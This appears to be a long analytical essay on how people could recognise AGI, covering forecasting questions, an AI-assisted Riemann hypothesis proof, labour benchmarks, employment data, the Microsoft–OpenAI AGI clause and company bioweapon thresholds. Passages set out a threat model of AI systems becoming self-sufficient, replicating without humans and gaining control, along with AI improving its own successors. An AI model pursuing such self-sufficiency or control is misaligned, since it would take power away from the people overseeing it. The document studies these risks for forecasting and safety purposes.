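- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize.
- Score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas.
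- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its own answers. The question was still open on Metaculus in June 2026, and the median forecast from about 1,700 people was June 2028.

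None of this sounds hard for a 2026 model, and the obstacles are mostly in the wording. Companies train their models on much of the internet, which contains many old SAT papers, so a leading model may well exceed the limit of ten, and outsiders can't check. The Loebner Prize no longer exists. Few companies have a reason to test their best model on a 1984 video game under the required conditions. Whoever rules on the question can apply the wording strictly, which may delay the ruling until years after the abilities arrived, or follow its spirit, which requires the kind of judgement that exact criteria were supposed to make unnecessary.

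A harder Metaculus question adds a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Some people think even these criteria are too weak. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small prediction market on Manifold, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator refusing to call the first qualifying system an AGI. The criteria may be too strict about model cars and still miss what people mean by general intelligence. A forecast on either Metaculus question predicts when a system will meet the listed criteria, but people who quote it as "the date of AGI" often leave those criteria out.

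One person can settle such a question faster, because nobody else has to agree. The creator of Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* listed some tasks and ruled in November 2025 that a single AI could do more than five of them. The forecaster who wrote *Hurtling through 2026* had named, among other things, a decent visual novel with two hours of play, made from a one-paragraph request. Two AI models, Sol and Fable, judged this "probably true", citing games on sale that are advertised as almost entirely made by AI. The forecaster suspected that their makers had done far more than write a paragraph, but thought that a model with a good general-purpose harness could probably meet the criteria anyway.

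### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's maintainers soon confirmed that the proof was correct, so there was little doubt that this warning sign had occurred.

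*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who called the proof the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the obvious canary for dangerously advanced AI. He added that after earlier successes, one could still ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. This is the selection effect in the example of the 100 problems, and naming a problem beforehand avoids it.

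There is little evidence that people named this sign more often than any other. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives one example, from the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis. Häggström remembered a second example, in a 2019 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, but on checking found that the post was about P versus NP, which is still unsolved. People had also named Go, driving and various household chores as signs. If the Riemann hypothesis was one sign among twenty, its likelihood ratio is closer to the 1.6 of the earlier example than to the 12. It was certainly among the most prominent, so the ratio is probably somewhere between the two.

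Forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stay open for much longer. A few days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was that it would be settled in 2035, and in July the estimate had been in the 2040s. According to Häggström, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. When someone asked Claude itself for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. It later recognised that its biggest mistake had been to ignore the question's hint that a proof might already exist.

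There were signs before the proof. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, and that Claude had failed but had proved something new about a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved known open problems, one of them on a weaker form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with another OpenAI announcement from that day. As with Fermi's chain reaction, very few people were in a position to know what was coming, and for most of the time they didn't know either.

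### What the proof revealed

Marcus argued that the proof did not show AGI had arrived, because an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it for months. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, is more mixed. He says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded together in a simpler setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Whether the need for guidance undermines the proof as evidence of AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and a proof that needed an expert's direction doesn't show that Claude meets that requirement. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, the guidance is a much weaker objection, since hardly any adult could have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis under anybody's guidance. Doctoral students also work under supervision, and nobody thinks this shows that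 they lack general intelligence.

Marcus makes a better point about the tools. Besides automatic checking, Claude relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that took people years to write and is probably of little use in other fields. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which relied on special-purpose methods that didn't carry over to much else. The comparison fits the checking software better than it fits Claude, a language model that can also write, program and translate. He also called the proof inelegant, at 250,000 pages, but a version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days.

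Other critics deny that the sign has occurred. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that this one does not meet that standard. Philosophers raised a similar worry about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s, so the objection was not invented to dismiss this result. But the forecasters asked whether anybody would settle the hypothesis, and the Lean check shows that it has been settled. Critics could have argued about what counts as a proof before the result, when it would have been harder to suspect them of changing the standard to reject it.

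Häggström, himself a mathematician, thinks the proof's effect on mathematics matters much less than what it implies about AI research. Mathematics and AI research draw on similar abilities, as do software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI has also advanced very fast. He therefore thinks the best systems may be able to start improving their successors within months, with a serious risk that people lose control. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares Anthropic to a company that has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody can build a bomb with it yet, but the same process may soon yield material for one.

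One suggestion is that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied that finding far more efficient AI methods may also turn out to be easier than everyone thought. His reply is a reason not to take comfort from that explanation, but it doesn't show that AI research is easier than people think.

The disagreement is over how much AI research resembles mathematics. Some of it can be scored quickly and definitively, for example by how fast a program runs or how well a small model predicts text. Other parts require expensive training runs, or judgement about which question to pursue, and no program can check those in seconds. The proof is strong evidence that AI can now solve extremely hard problems when a computer can verify the answer. It also raises the probability that AI will soon do much of AI research, but how much depends on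 how far that research can advance through checkable work. It provides very little evidence about the weaknesses that testers had found elsewhere, such as memory over weeks and counting things in pictures.

### Whether anyone's plans changed

Mowshowitz reports that the chance of somebody settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week in a real-money prediction market. He considers that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low. Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo that made Go players realise how far the program had surpassed them.

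Investors were calmer. Marcus noted that Anthropic's share price barely moved in after-hours trading, and quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who remarked that proving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. People had named such a proof as a sign that AI was becoming dangerous. The share price has little bearing on that, though it may reflect a good estimate of next year's profits.

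There was no widely accepted plan for what to do once the hypothesis was settled. Sutherland had expressed alarm in 2024 without saying what anyone should do. Häggström, who was already warning that little time remained, and Marcus, who already thought that people were overrating AI, both read the proof as support for their existing views. Neither they nor Mowshowitz points to a company, government or research group that changed course because of it.

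Yudkowsky suggested in 2017 that anyone who intends to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing and publishing the best plan they can think of, however bad it is. This habit would have left people better prepared, and such a plan could name the result that would trigger it. Some AI companies now do something similar with their own danger thresholds. By early December, only two weeks had passed since the proof, and large organisations seldom change direction that fast, so it may still have effects that nobody can see yet.

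## Recognising the threshold by its effects on work and the economy

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not change most people's working lives. People who judge AI by its effects on the world give that more weight than the difficulty of the theorem. They think AGI arrives when machines do the work that people now do for pay, so the evidence for it should appear in workplaces and economic statistics.

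### Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*). The sample of jobs in his lecture slides includes receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so the test covers physical as well as office work. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks it as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

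Nilsson also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. That fraction depends on when the list of jobs was drawn up. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines have since taken over most of that labour, so tractors and combine harvesters would score highly on a list from that year, although nobody would call them intelligent. On a current list, the score might never get very high, because people leave the jobs that machines have taken and move into ones that machines can't do.

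The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter has the same problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out another in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that the charter's definition describes the state of the world, though it seems to describe a machine. Their example is medical research, which can involve large experiments on people. If society won't let an AI run those experiments, the AI can't do the researcher's job, however capable it is.

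One could reply that the charter is about what a system could do if people let it. A surgeon who moves abroad without a local licence still knows how to operate. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody would know whether an AI could do most jobs until people had tried it in real workplaces, because a laboratory can't reproduce all the complications of a workplace. This difficulty is more serious because it applies even if the charter is read as describing ability.

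### Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the atomic bomb

The essay appeared during an argument over whether OpenAI's o3 was AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor asked why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when somebody had built it. The Manhattan Project had a clear test of success, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't. Its success also had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War and changing the balance of power between countries. By contrast, they expect that no level of AI capability will stand out from the levels around it, and that a system reaching any such level would have no immediate effect on the economy.

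Their reason is that new technology spreads slowly, a process economists call diffusion. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings around small motors on individual machines. Companies that adopt AI likewise have to find uses for it, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments have to write rules for it. Even in the Industrial Revolution, Narayanan and Kapoor note, growth averaged less than 3% a year. It was remarkable because it continued for decades.

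They also expect the slowest part of the economy to hold back the rest. Suppose making anything takes ten steps, each needing the same amount of labour, and AI takes over nine of them at no cost. Even if all the workers move to the tenth step, output can only rise tenfold. Over 30 years that is growth of about 8% a year, which is below the 10% in one of the definitions METR lists. If AI takes over only five steps, output can only double, which is growth of about 2.3% a year over the same period. An AI that found a way around the remaining steps would escape this limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor think many of them depend on laws, institutions and politics, which better technology doesn't remove.

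Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about danger. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined "powerful AI" partly by abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by actions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. The actions depend on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a critical level of capability beyond which people can't stay in control. Their argument depends on people continuing to withhold power from very capable systems. They believe that companies have commercial reasons to do so, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

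If a system's effects depend this much on what people do with it, nobody can know on the day of its release whether it will transform anything. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify an AGI only in retrospect. This is a stronger claim than saying that the evidence takes time to arrive, because whether the system is an AGI would depend on what people later do with it, just as whether a new novel is a classic depends on readers who haven't opened it yet.

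The conclusion holds only for definitions based on effects. Someone who defines AGI as a system with the abilities of a well-educated adult can test for those abilities straight away. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that passing such a test gives businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

They make an exception for AI that improves its own successors. They doubt that this could speed up research without limit, because research also needs computing power, money and data from the real world. But they admit that they could be wrong, and that some effects might then be sudden even if the wider economy changed slowly. They want early-warning systems for this kind of self-improvement, but don't regard them as detectors of AGI, since an AI could meet a definition of AGI while being far from able to improve its successors, or could improve them without meeting the definition.

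### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers can measure AI's ability to do paid work without waiting for employers to adopt it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The 240 projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and music. Each comes with a written brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. The projects took people 29 hours and cost $633 on average, though half cost $200 or less.

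Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported a large improvement the following July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a corrected figure of 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With so few projects, chance could move that score by almost five percentage points in either direction.

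Part of the rise came from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it judged the work acceptable or the money ran out. The models also improved. Under the July conditions, Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though it had three times the budget.

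Cost matters here in a way that it doesn't on an exam. Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that he doesn't think it matters whether models are generally intelligent, and the article, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, suggests that cost per task may matter far more. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee. The real figure is lower because most projects finished within the budget, but the client would also have to pay someone to pick out the acceptable results.

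Checking AI work is difficult. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators had put it at 6.3%. To catch the fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the model, and AI systems are still poor at using such software.

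### GDPval, and one model with two very different scores

OpenAI's own test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers more occupations. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and includes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's version with an expert's, without being told which was which.

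| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Written by experienced professionals |
| Typical product | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 6.3% | 84.9% |

Both scores are the share of tasks on which the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, yet GPT-5.5 does very well on one test and badly on the other. The GDPval figure is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Brand and Burnham compared the two tests for Epoch AI in February 2026. They thought the freelance projects were harder because they take longer and because models are generally weaker with pictures and sound than with text. The July results suggest that length is the less important reason. Systems did no worse on Remote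 Labor Index projects that take people longer. They could finish some long digital art and coding projects in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, so it doesn't work for this kind of labour.

Exam-style benchmarks can give different results from both tests. An exam question usually has one correct answer, while a client may reject a video that follows every instruction but looks amateurish. A good exam score also doesn't show whether a system can open the right files, keep a design consistent between two drawings or deliver files that aren't corrupt. In an analysis of failed projects on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, 46% failed because of poor quality and 36% because work was missing or unfinished, with some failing for more than one reason.

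Neither test covers whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and anything that requires talking to the client. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues, and its tasks state everything the system needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse. If AI can do 17 of a job's 20 tasks, the employer may need fewer people but still needs somebody for the other three. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that professionals would still have work even if AI scored near-perfectly, but would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Nilsson's measure, the fraction of jobs that AI can do, could stay low even if AI could do a very high fraction of tasks.

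### Unemployment, young workers and growth

The year and a half after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay partly tested their view, because AI capability rose very fast. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. That is strong evidence against AI having already put a large share of Americans out of work, and it fits the prediction of slow diffusion.

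The unemployment rate is a much poorer measure of how much work AI does, because it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. Suppose AI eliminates 2% of jobs every year and everyone affected finds other work after three months. After ten years, AI would have eliminated about a fifth of the original jobs, but the unemployment rate would be only half a percentage point higher than without AI. A high rate wouldn't prove much either, because unemployment can rise for other reasons, as it did in April 2020, when the pandemic pushed the US rate above 14%.

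An average can also hide a change that affects one group. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI would plausibly affect young people first, because a company can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff, and beginners often get the self-contained tasks that AI does best.

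The 19% is a gap between two groups, so the exposed group's employment could have fallen by more or less than that, or even grown. If the peers' employment had grown by 10%, the exposed group's would have shrunk by about 11%, but if the peers' had grown by 30%, the exposed group's would have grown by about 5%. Something other than AI could also have caused part of the gap, such as a slump in hiring programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI.

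Even if AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't show that AI is general, because a narrow program that drafted routine documents well could also reduce the demand for beginners. Employment figures can show that AI's consequences have changed, but not whether an AGI or a cheaper, more limited tool caused the change.

People's work may change before their employment does. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. But OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from that conclusion, and freelancers could be losing other work even if AI-related projects are larger.

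Growth figures are also hard to interpret. GDP counts the construction of a data centre as output, so a building boom can raise growth before AI has replaced any workers. If AI makes a service almost free, measured output may even fall while people use the service more. World growth of 10% a year for several years would be hard to attribute to anything but AI, but most people would probably have noticed the change by then without the figures.

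### Evidence that comes too late, or misses the laboratory

Economic evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and GDP growth "lagging indicators", and they built GDPval partly to assess what models could do before they were widely used. At the pace METR measured in early 2026, AI's time horizon doubles about seven times in two years. If a system's effects took that long to appear in the statistics, the newest systems would by then be handling software tasks more than a hundred times as long.

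If the effects spread through the economy over decades, governments can learn about them two years late and still have time to respond. But they can't rely on the statistics if the first serious effect is sudden or happens somewhere the statistics don't cover.

An AI company could use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. If the model replaced 5,000 of the company's employees, US unemployment would rise by about 0.003 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. Yet those employees might be the ones who design the next model. Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote METR's analysis of pretraining loss, wrote in early 2026 that AI companies were already trying to automate as much of their own research as they could.

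Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early-warning systems for this possibility, and their general argument about diffusion doesn't rule it out, because a company can use a model on its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts and schools to reorganise. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval can provide evidence sooner than employment figures, but only if somebody runs them on the unreleased model. They also measure freelance and office work, so a model could be excellent at AI research and still fail at a freelance task such as producing an acceptable drawing of a bathroom.

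### An AI population that could survive without people

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because people can easily water it down. She proposes watching for a more concrete milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population, made up of AI systems and the machines and factories that support them. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

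To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to use robots to repair power stations and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build somewhere to put them. Over time they would have to find new materials and sources of energy, which would require new science. Lacking one ability could be enough for them to fail, since if they could do everything except repair the electricity grid, their computers would eventually stop.

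Like the charter's definition, this one depends on what people do with AI as well as what AI can do. If power companies kept using human repair crews, a population of AIs might not meet the definition even though they were capable of running the grid. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, with AI in widespread use across the industry at most a couple of years after it becomes able to do the work. If suppliers were slow to automate, she thinks AI companies could take over the suppliers' work themselves.

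Her forecast conflicts less with Narayanan and Kapoor's than it seems to, because they were writing about the whole economy and she is writing about one industry and its suppliers. Her argument is most convincing for software and chip design, and less so for mines and power stations, which need large physical investments and whose operators are not especially quick to adopt new software.

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so tracking progress towards self-sufficiency could help people judge that danger. She warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, because AIs might gain control while they still relied on people for physical work.

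As a test for AGI, the criterion would produce very few false positives but many false negatives. For example, a system that outdid every scientist and lawyer but had no robots would fail. Nobody can run the test, so observers would have to judge whether the AIs could replace the people still working in mines, factories and power stations. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure. But mines, chip factories and large numbers of robots are hard to hide, so outsiders could probably follow progress towards this milestone more easily than progress inside a laboratory.

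Cotra thought in early 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She guessed that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absolutely crazy.

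## Who declares that the threshold has been crossed

Researchers can argue for years about whether AGI has arrived, but two companies with money at stake need someone to decide. Microsoft and OpenAI were in that position until April 2026.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by late 2025. In return it got a licence to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI. OpenAI's board alone could decide when the company had built an AGI. These terms would have left a nonprofit's board, rather than an investor, in control of the most powerful systems.

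Fortune (2025) reports that people also saw the board's power to declare AGI as possible leverage for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" is so loose that Microsoft would have struggled to prove such a declaration wrong.

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the documents, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't end the licence with a system too weak to earn investors their full return. But the definition doesn't require a system to have broad abilities,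 so a narrow program that designed very profitable drugs could qualify. "Able to generate" is also open to dispute, since somebody would have to forecast the profits.

On October 28, 2025, the companies announced new terms in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

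| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
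| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. At an illustrative OpenAI revenue of $50 billion a year, each year of delay would have given Microsoft $10 billion and another year of exclusive rights.

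Using a panel made the decision less partisan, but it did not make it easier. The joint statement did not name the panel's members or define AGI, so the experts would have had to choose among definitions that researchers have disputed for years, knowing that billions of dollars could depend on their choice.

The panel's role lasted six months. The April statement makes the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and got payments that a declaration of AGI could no longer cut short. The payments to Microsoft are now capped, and OpenAI can sell through other cloud companies, but it lost a possible early exit from the payments. Both companies said they wanted more predictability.

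### The declarations of September 2026

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, declaring AGI no longer had any effect on the payments or the licence. Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In an interview that the AGI Society quotes, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

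Both men had a commercial interest, since OpenAI was launching a product and Nvidia is one of its major partners. This weakens their statements as evidence, though they could still be right. If executives would be about as likely to announce AGI without having built it, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and readers should rely on the test results instead. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

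Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3. Toby Walsh replied that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, how well a system adapts to new problems. Rebecca Johnson objected that the announcement was much too quick to declare a new era on the basis of particular tests. She also asked why economic value should define general intelligence, since OpenAI's charter leaves out care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning unless somebody pays for them.

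The AGI Society published its review on September 10. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 result, it lists scores that OpenAI had reported for Astra:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a text-only command window) | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

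The 72.6% is for the skill that Brockman singled out. It leaves plenty of room for improvement, though it may be enough for a useful product.

The review then compares Astra against tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence over the decades. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Other tests, such as the coffee test and the robot student test, need a body, which Astra doesn't have. The review also includes the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, which Marcus had cited in his reply to Huang.

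Nobody had therefore run many of the tests proposed over the decades for recognising AGI. Some would be expensive, and after systems had easily passed weakened versions of the imitation game for years, few researchers still believed that it would settle anything. The missing results could have gone either way, so they are a reason to doubt anyone who was certain in September that Astra was an AGI, or certain that it was not.

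The declarations didn't settle how people use the term either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", after asking it to do things such as start a profitable business and carry out original research.

### Biological weapons: acting without a verdict

AI companies also set thresholds for specific dangers and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

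These thresholds are narrower than AGI, but nobody can test for them directly, because that would mean making a weapon. Companies use substitute tests, and the automated ones no longer provide much evidence about CB-1. Anthropic treats the experts' average of 0.221 on a practical virology exam as a notable score, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The model also passed the 0.80 mark on two long planning tasks. Anthropic intends to drop another automated test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work in a living cell.

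Even with these results, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model has crossed CB-1. It acts as though the model has, and applies filters, access controls and extra security.

Acting under this kind of uncertainty can be reasonable. If safeguards cost C and crossing the threshold without them would cause an expected harm of H, they are worth having whenever the probability of a crossing is above C/H. If the harm is 100 times the cost, safeguards are worth having at any probability above 1%, so a company doesn't need to know whether the probability is 10% or 90%. For a more drastic response, such as halting development, C might be half of H. The company would then need to think a crossing more likely than not, so the quality of the evidence would matter more.

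OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for "high" biological capability to ChatGPT agent while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets an alert below each of its critical levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks. It had not reached the critical level, but the alert meant that a version released within months might.

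For CB-2, Anthropic relies mostly on human judgment. Experts tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

In a separate exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

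That sounds a lot like a model standing in for scarce expertise. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Five teams are a small sample, and protecting a crop is a different problem from building a weapon, so the exercise doesn't refute Anthropic's verdict. But it shows that the verdict depends on how much weight the company gives each kind of evidence. Despite its verdict, Anthropic added further restrictions on biology research.

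In November, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

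Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. He expects a step change once somebody finds a way around the models' weaknesses, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His doubt is well founded, because a model might cross the threshold after its release. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, outside researchers raised the scores of unchanged Claude models to 99% by writing better software around them. If somebody did the same for biology, the model would cross the threshold months after the company had tested it and found it safe. Testing before release can detect a jump between one model and the next, but not gains from methods invented later.

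The wording of a threshold can also change the verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and AI research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may already give attackers significant help but don't meet the new definition. Under the old wording, the same models might therefore have crossed the threshold.

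In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the new definitions are more detailed, which should make them easier to apply. But a company that rewrites a threshold while its models are close to it invites the same suspicion as a sceptic who changes the criteria for AGI after a machine has met them.

### Novices in a laboratory

The virology exam and the experts' ratings both measure what a model can tell people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether people can use the advice. They gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models.

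Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. At about that time, OpenAI's o3 was scoring roughly twice as high as expert virologists on the exam that Anthropic uses. Someone who had seen only the exam scores would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory. Written advice can't give beginners manual skill, and they may not know what to ask when an experiment fails.

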